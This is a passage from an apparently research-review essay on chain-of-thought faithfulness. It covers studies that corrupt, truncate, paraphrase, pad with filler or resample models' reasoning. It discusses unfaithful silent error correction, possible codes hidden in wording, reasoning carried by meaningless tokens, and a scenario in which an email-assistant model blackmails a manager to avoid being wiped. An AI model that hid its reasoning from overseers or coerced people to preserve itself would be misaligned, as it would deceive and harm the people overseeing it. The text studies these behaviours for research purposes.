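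Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by reading the continuations. They took correct chains that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for maths word problems, changed one number in each, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would make the final answer wrong if the model carried it through, so a correct answer meant that the model had recovered.

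In one problem, a ten-acre farm produces five tons of grapes per acre, and each ton makes two barrels of wine. The altered chain says that the number of tons per acre is 7. The model then multiplies 10 acres by 5 tons and reaches the right answer, 100 barrels, without mentioning the 7. In another problem, a man eats 60 yogurts that cost $5.00 for four. The altered chain has 16 where it should have 15, and the model continues to 16.5 sets of yogurts and a bill of $82.50, when the correct bill is $75.

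A third case falls in between. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's total from $125 to $123 in two places. The model used the false figure to calculate Daisy's share, getting $173, but used the correct $125 for Samantha when it added the three amounts, reaching $398 instead of $400. The error affected only part of the calculation, which cannot be seen from a count of changed answers.

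Yee and colleagues labelled a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or immediately stated the correct value. They labelled it unfaithful if it showed no such sign or if incoherent text came between the error and the recovery. When the error increased a value by 1, GPT-4 recovered in 73% to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Opus in 58% to 68%. GPT-4 usually left a visible sign of the recovery, while Opus left one in under 5% of all its responses.

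Opus must have detected the error in at least some of its silent recoveries, because the size of the error affected how often it recovered. When Yee and colleagues increased the number by 101 instead of 1 in the same experiment, Opus recovered in 83% to 97% of cases, still almost always silently. If it had ignored the altered step, the size of the error could not have mattered. The label "unfaithful" describes what the model wrote about the error and leaves open whether the model detected it.

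Other changes to the surrounding text had similar effects. Replacing ten random characters earlier in the chain raised Opus's recovery rate to between 98% and 100%, again without comment, as though the misprints had made it rely less on the text. GPT-4 recovered from at least 95% of errors in a number it could copy from earlier in the text, but from only 26% to 54% when the same false number appeared twice. How much an answer depends on a step thus varies with the surrounding text. Yee and colleagues also infer that the two kinds of recovery have different mechanisms, because they respond differently to such changes. The evidence for that is weaker, since the larger error increased both kinds for Llama 3.

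### How hard the task is for the model

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with three newer small open models, one of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took questions the model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, and let it continue. They sorted the continuations into three types: silent bypass, where the model goes on as if the error were not there; self-correction, where it says that something is wrong; and error propagation, where it follows the error to a wrong answer.

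Another language model did most of the sorting, and its labels for the first two categories depended on how its instructions were phrased. Across four phrasings, the share of surviving answers it classed as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human readers agreed with each other on 97.4% of 500 cases but with the published three-way labels on only 76.0%, mainly because the model judge had recorded corrections that neither reader could find. People can evidently agree on whether a text mentions an error, so human readers should check any automatic count of "ignored" steps.

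Error propagation was a steadier measure because it counts only cases where the final answer is wrong. The table gives its rate on GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

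For Gemma and Llama, errors did more damage on tasks that were harder for the model. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Lanham and colleagues had suggested, as one possible explanation of their own scores, that a model may rely more on its chain when it can't do the task well without one.

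A model's answer to a hard question may also be so fragile that any disturbance changes it. Jia and Mu have some evidence against this explanation, because wrong continuations reused words from the inserted error more often than correct ones did. But the contrast between benchmarks is probably smaller than it appears in the table. In a random sample, the human readers found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the published labels. The scoring program had marked some correct answers there as wrong.

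The type of error mattered more in some cases than the paper's summary suggests, because an error changes the answer only if it affects the part of the step that the model is using. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation, and whether the error was numerical or verbal accounts for 0.8%. Yet on multi-step arithmetic, an altered number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while a misleading sentence did so only 18.6% of the time.

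On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the distilled DeepSeek model followed errors least, although it was less accurate than Gemma on both. Jia and Mu think that its training gave it a habit of checking. If so, a low rate of changed answers means something different for this kind of model than for an older one, because it may come from closer attention to the steps. However, the errors went into steps that the model wrote after its long passage of thinking, when it may already have found the answer.

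*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) intervened in reasoning models' own chains at fixed points and sampled many continuations. It reports that changes of style, as well as errors of content, can impair recovery, so even a changed answer may be a reaction to text that the model would not have written. It also treats recovery as requiring extra tokens, which suggests that a silent repair could be detected by checking whether the model writes more after a corrupted step than after a sound one.

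### Edits with a known consequence

When a corrupted step changes an answer, the new answer may not be the one the error implies. Lanham and colleagues counted any change in the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from an intermediate structure, so each edit to that structure has exactly one correct answer.

In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted statements as true or false. The grade is the weighted total, so changing one mark changes it by a known amount. In the other tasks, the structure is a set of yes-or-no answers about a factual claim, a query on a table, or a step-by-step trace of the variables in a short computer program. The experimenters tested twelve models, with the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode switched off.

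The study first measured how often a model's answer agreed with the structure it had produced. It then edited the structure, asked the model again, and measured how often the answer agreed with both the original structure before the edit and the edited structure afterward. If a model derives its answer from the structure, the second rate should be close to the first. On three of the four tasks, it was lower by roughly 20 percentage points on average. On the table task the gap was about 7 points, but the answers had often disagreed with the structure even before the edit.

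For Qwen3-235B, the largest model, the effect of the edit depended on the task. On chemistry grading, its answers matched the rubric 83% of the time both before and after the edit. On program traces, the match rate fell from 74% to 17%, below the smallest Qwen model's 26%. This is most likely because the rubric is the only good way to arrive at the grade, whereas a capable model can work out a program's output from the code, which is still in the prompt.

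By the measure of Somov and colleagues, that counts as unfaithful. But the edited trace is false, and a model that keeps to the code gets the program's output right. So the measure penalises the independence one would want from a careful programmer. To test whether models were rejecting the edits on purpose, Somov and colleagues told two models of about 8 billion parameters to follow the edited structure regardless. The strongest version of the instruction called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Qwen3-8B then followed the chemistry rubrics more often, with agreement before and after the edit rising from 52% to 63%. On program traces it stayed at 30%, and on fact-checking it fell from 31% to 21%. Such an instruction should have overridden a deliberate preference for the original evidence, so that preference can explain only part of the gap.

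The models may have tried to follow the structure but failed to apply the rule. Somov and colleagues gave eight of them a tool that did the final computation, so the model only had to pass the structure along. The gap shrank to below 3 points in most cases. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was difficulty with the computation. For program traces, they say instead that the tool had blocked a shortcut. Either explanation could apply to all of the results, because the tool both did the computation for the model and made the structure the only way to reach the answer.

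Models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that removed one. This may be because the two edits apply to different questions, rather than because models are biased toward errors. A model can receive a correction only where its own structure was wrong, and it probably handles those questions badly in any case.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) returned to free-form chains in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* and tried to score every sentence. Their True-Thinking Score addresses a weakness of ordinary corruption tests. If a chain does a calculation and then checks it, an error put into the check may not change the answer, because the calculation is still correct. But the check might have corrected the answer if the calculation had been wrong. They therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them corrupted.

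The procedure starts from y\*, the answer the model gives after its full chain, whether right or wrong. To score a step, the experimenters discard everything after it and add the words "The final result is", which makes the model answer at once. They record the probability of y\*. Then they add a random amount between −3 and 3 to the step's numbers, or delete the step if it has none, and record the probability again. They repeat both measurements after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps.

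```
necessity   = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact)
              − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps corrupted, step intact)
              − P(y* | earlier steps corrupted, step altered)

score       = ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| ) / 2
```

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a step that pushes the model away from y\* scores as high as one that pushes it towards y\* by the same amount. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model has solved the television problem and then checks its result.

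| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Corrupted | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is the average of 0.01 and 0.60, which is 0.305. That is high for this measure, although the check was hardly necessary in the chain that the model actually wrote. Nearly all of the score comes from a situation that the experimenters created, so it indicates that the model *can* use the step but is weaker evidence that it did. A step with a difference of 0.305 in both rows would get the same score, so distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the two terms separately.

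Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative, and report the share that score 0.005 or less, which means a step's two differences add up to no more than 0.01. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored that low, as did over 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters. In the chains of a small distilled Qwen model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were self-checks.

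These shares of idle steps are specific to this test, and two of its features probably inflate them. The model must answer immediately after the step, so an early step is credited only for its immediate effect on the answer. The test also relies on the probability of y\*, which will be close to zero whether or not the step is intact if the model has no idea of the answer yet. The step will then look idle even if everything afterwards builds on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps score higher on average, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some causal routes.

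The other problem is that corrupting the earlier steps may leave the answer in them. One of the paper's examples of a decorative check comes from a trigonometry problem whose answer is cot x. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than a billionth, with both intact and corrupted context. But the earlier steps had already ended in "cot x", and a procedure that changes only numbers would leave that expression unchanged. The model could read the answer from those steps in both conditions, so the test with corrupted context was unlikely to show whether the check could support the answer by itself.

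Pruning tests the score without relying on a threshold. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in chains written by Nemotron3-Super-120B by score, removed some of them and gave the model the rest. Without the lowest-scoring half, the model kept most of its accuracy on MATH. When they removed the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy dropped quickly. The score therefore identifies steps that the model can do without even when all of them are removed together, which testing each step alone would not establish. However, the remaining steps contain results that the model may have reached through the deleted ones, so answering from a pruned chain is easier than writing one.

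They then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 pruned chains. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its reasoning became shorter. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but its table shows an average of 732 tokens before training and 488 after, a cut of one third. The 66% figure may come from the new length, which is about 66% of the old one. On the easier GSM8K problems, length fell from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The trained model could therefore do as well with shorter chains, but this doesn't settle what the deleted steps had done for the original model, because training had changed it.

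## Paraphrase and filler: whether the content of the steps does the work

If cutting or corrupting a chain of reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on the text, but the change could have come from the text's style, length or wording rather than its meaning. An answer inferred from premises should change when their content changes, but not when only their wording does. For example, if a teacher rewrites a pupil's "24% of 30%" as "0.24 times 0.3", the pupil should still get 7.2%.

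Changes of content and changes of wording can be combined in four ways. For the television problem they look like this:

| | Wording kept | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|
| Content kept | The original chain, which leads to D | Paraphrase: "24% of 30%" becomes "0.24 times 0.3". An inferred answer stays at D. |
| Content changed | Corruption: "24%" becomes "20%". An inferred answer moves towards 6%. | Filler: rows of dots replace the chain. An inferred answer loses the support the chain gave it. |

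In the bottom row, "wording kept" means the smallest possible edit, since changing the content requires changing at least one word. If the answer changes under corruption but not under paraphrase, the model is behaving as if it inferred the answer from the content of the steps. If paraphrase alone changes the answer, something in the phrasing matters, perhaps a hidden code or just the tone. If the answer stays the same under all three edits, it does not need the chain. If dots work as well as the real chain, and better than no chain, the model benefits from the presence of text, regardless of its content.

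### Rewording the chain

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model might store useful information in its punctuation or word choice, where a reader would not notice it. They suggested that training could encourage this by rewarding correct answers while favouring short ones, or by discouraging some kinds of stated reasoning. To check, they had a language model reword the first sentence of a chain of reasoning, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the original model continued from the reworded text and gave its answer. The rewording model was not given the question, so it had no basis for steering the text towards the right option. They did not reword whole chains, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the original model could copy it.

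Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every task when the beginning of the chain of thought was reworded, in a model that had not been trained for the test. Lanham and colleagues conclude that phrasing is unlikely to explain the gains from chain of thought. But on seven of their eight tasks, all except the algebra problems, the chain raised accuracy by less than five percentage points or lowered it, so there was very little gain that a code in the wording could explain. They also measured accuracy in this test, not whether each answer stayed the same, so individual answers may have changed unnoticed.

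Rewording also rarely keeps the content exactly the same. In their printed example, the conclusion of the original chain is that being waves is the *only* similarity between light and sound. In the paraphrase, this becomes a claim that they are similar in being waves but differ in many ways.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, a newer study, found a larger effect when it tested paraphrase on nine open reasoning models, again without training them for it. Another model rewrote everything up to a chosen point, between 10% and 90% of the way through the chain, and the original model then continued eight times. The models usually still reached the right answer, but rewording lowered their accuracy, shortened their chains, and made expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" rarer. The study had kept only problems that every model had already solved,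 so accuracy could do little but fall. That selection would not explain the shorter chains or the rarer expressions of doubt.

One example shows how rewriting keeps the mathematics but removes the hesitation. The original chain introduces two digits, a and b, then turns to whether there is a simpler way, ending with "Let me see." The rewritten chain states that one can use the number N directly.

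It is unclear whether hesitation counts as content. "Let me check" is not a premise that could support an answer, so on a narrow view the paraphrase kept everything that mattered when it dropped the phrase. But the phrase influences what the model does next, and a person who writes it is indicating how much she trusts her last line. A drop in accuracy after rewording is therefore poor evidence of a secret code, because the rewording may have removed hesitation that helped the model.

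### Training on paraphrases

Rewording a chain midway also gives the model text unlike its own. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that asking a model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics by 7%. Instead of rewording chains midway, the researchers therefore had an older Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct chains from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained the base model (the network before its reasoning training) to write chains in the paraphrased style. They trained a second copy on the original chains.

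The two copies reached nearly the same accuracy. If the original wording had carried information that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. A variant that paraphrased the chains in separate chunks, with a less consistent style, did do worse, especially in smaller models. The researchers had expected that an unfamiliar or uneven style might be harder to learn, whether or not the original wording encoded information.

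This is good evidence that a model can do well on these problems without the original phrasing. It is less direct evidence about the original model, whose answers might have depended on wording that a retrained copy learned to do without. The researchers also admit that a paraphrase might leave a code intact or change it reversibly.

In one of their example chains, the model correctly finds that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and writes that it will double-check. The paraphrase has "This is wrong" at that point. So the paraphraser changed the content of some steps, here by rejecting a correct result, but training on such chains still gave nearly the same accuracy.

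### Rows of dots

Filler tests check whether the chain helps only by giving the model more computation. The model computes at every token and can use the results later, so even a row of dots adds computation that it could use to work on the problem.

Lanham and colleagues replaced each chain of thought with dots, trying lengths from zero up to that of the longest of the 100 chains for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly with longer rows of dots, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text. The model, which had not been trained to use dots, apparently gained nothing from the extra tokens.

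Anthropic found much the same on mathematics, even with training. A model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, as did one trained to leave its scratchpad empty. Counting was therefore not enough for the model to solve these problems well.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use dots for some tasks. They trained a small 34-million-parameter network from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must decide whether the list contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

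Half the training examples contained a written chain of pairwise sums, and the other half had dots instead. On lists of twelve items, the trained model was right 100% of the time with dots. Models trained to answer immediately reached 66%, which is close to guessing, despite five times as many training steps. On a second puzzle, about pairs, accuracy was 95.1% with a written chain, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

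Pfau and colleagues explain how dots could do this. At each dot, the model can add one pair of items, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum. At the answer, it can look across all the dots for a match. No addition depends on the result of another, so the model can do them in parallel.

Dots don't help in the same way when each operation needs the result of the last. When a model writes a result down, the result re-enters the network at its first layer, where the next computation can use it. Values computed at a dot can only feed into higher layers at later positions, so the number of layers still limits how many operations can run in sequence. Transformers without a written chain belong to a class of highly parallel problem-solvers called TC⁰, and Pfau and colleagues show that they remain in this class when given a polynomial number of dots. They therefore do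 not expect dots to help with a problem such as determining whether a network of points is connected, which a sufficiently long written chain can solve.

The models also needed the right kind of training to use the dots. A model trained only on sequences with dots stayed at about 71% on longer lists, no better than one without dots. Models trained on chains whose later steps depended on earlier ones also mostly failed to use the dots.

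Others deliberately train models to use meaningless tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), for instance, introduces tokens with no ordinary meaning and trains the model to use them as its reasoning trace in place of a verbal chain.

### Gains from filler without training

More recent large models can benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) credit the first such findings to Greenblatt, who reported them for commercial models in 2025. Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions that require an unstated intermediate result, such as "What is Mozart's age at death plus 93?" The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning steps, either immediately or after a run of dots, numbers or letters.

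| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54%, 72% | – |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21.1%, 24.1% | 27.3%, 35.6% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1%, 61.0% | 18.4%, 36.4% |

The prompts included five worked examples containing filler, so the models had seen the format. Dots, counting and the alphabet all gave similar gains, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, also improved with filler when the experimenters suppressed its normal chain of thought. On the equations, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it wrote out 25 counting tokens itself.

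Brauer and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain inside the model. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the internal values at the dots from the first question into the second. This raised the first question's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible outputs for the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The answer therefore depends on what the model has computed at the dots, even though the dots look identical in both questions.

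DeepSeek V3 computes differently with dots than with written steps. When it writes out a solution to the equations, each intermediate value becomes readable inside the network just before the model writes it. With dots, the values appear in the same order across layers as when the model answers immediately, but spread over more positions. This fits the account by Pfau and colleagues, in which dots provide extra capacity for parallel computation.

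A gain from filler doesn't always come from work on the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler on 13 models, with no training, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. In one multiplication experiment with Qwen3-235B, they prevented the filler tokens from drawing on any of the preceding text, including the question, and the gain remained. The model could not have been multiplying at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

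The choice of filler made a difference too. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, a fixed list of animal names helped it more than Fibonacci numbers did. Neither list has any content relevant to the code, so these answers depended on the filler's wording. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without worked examples helped the most when the prompt included five or ten worked examples. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train a lasting benefit into the same model, by reinforcement learning and by imitation, but neither method worked.

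Such effects also seem confined to certain tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what frontier models can do without a chain of thought, found practically no effect of filler when it combined results from many benchmarks. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately. The studies that found gains used short, artificial problems, and Baherwani and colleagues chose tasks with brief questions so that the filler would add proportionately more computation. The effect is real, but these results don't justify assuming that it accounts for much of what a chain of thought contributes to ordinary problems.

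### Traces from the wrong maze

Filler dots have no meaning that a model could ignore. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested text that has a meaning, but the wrong one. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving its path, the network wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists the cells the algorithm examines, with the distance travelled to reach each one and an estimate of the distance left. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program can check whether every line of a trace is valid for the maze.

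For some networks, the experimenters shuffled the training data so that each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's trace. A person who tried to follow such a trace would walk into walls. The networks trained on swapped traces nevertheless did about as well as those trained on matching ones, or better:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
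| Corridors without loops | Same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Caves made by a random walk | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Open mazes with loops | Same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Open mazes with loops | Corridors without loops | 40.8% | 45.8% |

The swapped networks wrote no valid traces. A network trained on the corridor mazes without traces found a correct path only 10.0% of the time. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, raised the swapped network's score on those mazes to 99.5%, but the network still wrote no valid traces.

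The traces evidently did not help these networks through their meaning. The table compares networks that were trained differently, so it does not show whether a finished network's answer depends on its trace. The irrelevant traces may have helped during training, for example by teaching the network about coordinates and neighbouring cells. The experimenters note that swapped traces still contain general information about mazes. Measuring dependence would require cutting or altering a single trained network's trace before it answers.

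A further experiment varied the share of swapped traces. A small share lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy recovered and eventually equaled or exceeded that of the network with matching traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Another possible explanation is that a network can learn either to use the content of its traces or to ignore it, and that mixing matching and swapped traces makes both harder to learn.

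They also report that networks trained on matching traces sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid trace, more often on harder mazes. This is weaker evidence that the traces lack meaning, because one faulty line makes a whole trace invalid under their test, and the network may have used the rest. They claim only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret.

### What the answer has to depend on

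*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, the symbols a model produces before its answer, from reasoning text, which is those same symbols read as English. According to the paper, the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass of the model to the next, and we should not assume that their English meaning describes that state.

The causal condition concerns the text in this sense, and a row of dots contains no premises. Yet with dots, DeepSeek V3 solves equations that it fails to solve without them, so some of its answers depend counterfactually on the dots. The model may well infer those answers from values it has computed internally, but it does not infer them from the dots. Anyone who uses dependence as a criterion for inference from the written steps therefore has to specify dependence on their content, which a changed answer alone does not show.

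Truncation results should be re-examined for the same reason. Deleting a step removes both its content and the positions at which the model could have computed something. A fairer comparison would replace the step with filler of equal length. The 2023 model gained nothing from dots, so the lack of this control probably did little to distort the original experiments. But filler alone raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations by 30 percentage points, so deleting its steps could make their content look far more important than it was.

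## Resampling: what the model would have written instead

In the tests so far, the experimenter replaces a removed step with a demand for the answer, a false figure, a paraphrase or a row of dots. But if a model had not written that 0.24 times 0.3 is 7.2%, it would very likely not have written dots instead. It might have set up an equation, or restated the question and done the same multiplication a sentence later.

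In resampling, the model writes the replacement. The experimenter deletes a sentence and everything after it, has the model continue from that point to a final answer, and repeats this many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so the continuations differ, and the share that reach each answer estimates how likely that answer was. The experimenter then compares these continuations with ones that keep the sentence and start just after it.

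It matters that resampling also discards the text after the step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted one step at a time, or replaced it with repetitions of "Let me think...", and kept the rest of the chain. The answer often stayed the same, which the paper attributes to the model recovering it from other, redundant steps. For example, a later line that mentions 7.2% reveals the result of a deleted multiplication. Under resampling, the model has to write that line again or answer without it.

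### Comparing a sentence with its alternatives

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult maths questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. The model wrote 100 continuations at every sentence.

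Many replacement sentences mean the same as the original, and those reveal little about what the original contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. A small separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as dissimilar if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and replacement. The importance of a sentence S is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

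```
importance(S) = D[ answers with a dissimilar sentence in place of S,
                   answers with S kept ]

D[p, q] = sum over all answers a of  p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )
```

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of continuations answer D and 10% answer C with the multiplication in place, and that 60% answer D and 40% answer C when a dissimilar sentence replaces it. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

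Which sentences matter most depends on the test. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer before and after each sentence, as in a truncation test, calculations made the largest difference. Under resampling, the most important sentences were those that state a plan, express uncertainty or backtrack. A smaller Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. This is probably because a calculation often follows from an earlier plan. If the experimenters delete the calculation, the model does it again, but if they delete a plan, the model may write a quite different one.

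In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by noting that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three, and the right answer is 19. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the continuations become steadily less likely to reach 19. In sentence 13 the model sets out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of correct continuations rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not show this rise, because it has not yet done the conversion.

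Bogdan and colleagues used the same continuations to measure how one sentence affects another. In a problem about the digits printed on the pages of a book, the model writes that the difference is 187 − 98 = 89. This sentence raises by 0.24 the probability that the model will write "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", and makes several later checks more likely too. The difference is off by one because the model missed one of the 4s. The doubt depends on this result and changes what the model writes next, but the model does not find the mistake and ends with an incorrect answer.

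These findings do not fit well with the causal condition, which concerns premises. A decision to convert a number to decimal leads the model to write the sentences that support 19, but it is not itself a premise from which 19 follows. The supporting sentences may score low because the model would have written them anyway once it had the plan. Ranking sentences by their effect on the answer therefore does not rank the reasons for it.

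The sample was also small, and Bogdan and colleagues deliberately chose questions with uncertain outcomes. They left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. So the results describe the part of a chain where the answer is still open, and are little help in estimating how much of an ordinary chain has no effect on the answer.

### Content that comes back

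A model can restate a sentence the experimenter has removed, because the question and the earlier steps remain in its context, and whatever made the sentence likely the first time usually makes it likely again. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives two examples from competition mathematics, in which the model kept the first 75% of a solution and regenerated the rest. The new ending recovered the same core reasoning and answer when the original solution was correct, and continued along a similar mistaken line when it was flawed.

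If the removed content returns two sentences later, the answer may stay the same even though the model needs that content. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this with a measure they call resilience. They resample from the position of the removed sentence and find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they count the content as having returned and resample again from that point. Resilience is the number of rounds before there is no close match.

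They also propose a stricter measure of importance, which compares answers given with the sentence in place to answers from continuations where nothing similar appears at that point or later. In the television problem, if a continuation postpones the multiplication by one sentence, the earlier measure counts it as a case without the multiplication, while the stricter measure excludes it.

### Does a stated motive matter?

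Macar and colleagues tried both measures on a scenario in which some models resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that the firm will wipe the assistant at five o'clock, that a manager called Kyle Johnson is in charge of this, and that Johnson is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times at every sentence. Another model sorted the sentences into types, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, making a plan and stating a wish to survive.

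Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. A reader of these chains would probably conclude from such sentences that the model blackmails Johnson to save itself, but their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. A shift from 53% to 50% in a choice between two outcomes gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that formulate a plan scored clearly higher, whereas the earlier measure had shown little difference between the types.

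Plans score high partly because the measure counts only continuations in which nothing like the plan ever appears, and a chain that never mentions threatening Johnson is unlikely to end in a threat. Because the continuations are selected by what appears later in them, they may also differ from the original in other ways.

The low score for self-preservation sentences is more informative, because a chain can easily end in blackmail without mentioning survival. The sorting rules also count a plan that emphasises self-preservation as one of these sentences, which should, if anything, have raised their score. In a separate test, inserting self-preservation sentences into the chains hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

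Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences are after-the-fact rationalisation, though they call the result a null finding and not definitive evidence about self-preservation. Another possible explanation is that a concern with survival comes from the prompt, which tells Alex to consider what its situation implies for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals", and from the emails, which announce the wipe several times. That concern could affect the model whether or not the model writes it down. The experiment is good evidence that the sentences make little difference, but it does not test the effect of the threat of being wiped.

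### Replacements from the model and from outside

The prepared errors in corruption tests, like the forced endings in truncation tests, are usually off-policy. A sentence that the same model wrote in another chain is usually off-policy too, because it belongs to a different context. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with on-policy ones, which the model could plausibly have written at that point.

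To find out how much this matters, the experimenters inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail, or from exposing private information in a related scenario. The sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested a pause or an alternative, or questioned the plan or its consequences. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from other chains by the same model. For the on-policy version, the experimenters had the model write several possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

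The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final outcome, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behaviour. The difference remained when the experimenters inserted the sentences at random positions.

The immediate effects were much more alike:

| Effect on the text just after the insertion | Handwritten | From another model | From another chain by the same model | Resampled on-policy |
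|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: change of plan | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Maths problems: no effect | 9.2% | 24.2% | 22.5% | 32.3% |
| Maths problems: change of plan | 64.7% | 49.9% | 48.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as an on-policy one. The model must often have returned to its original course afterwards, so looking only at the final outcome would have underestimated the sentence's effect. On maths problems, handwritten sentences had an immediate effect more often than on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. The finding that artificial edits understate effects therefore applies to decisions like the one in the blackmail scenario, and should not be extended directly to the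 corruption tests, most of which used problems with a right answer.

The on-policy sentences may also work better because they are more specific. After speculating that Johnson's lover might have his passcode, the model writes "However, that's speculative", which responds to that guess, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere. Macar and colleagues also had an agent write sentences with access to the probabilities the model assigned to them, and these still worked less well than resampled ones. High probability is therefore not enough, as one would expect if relevance to the preceding lines also matters.

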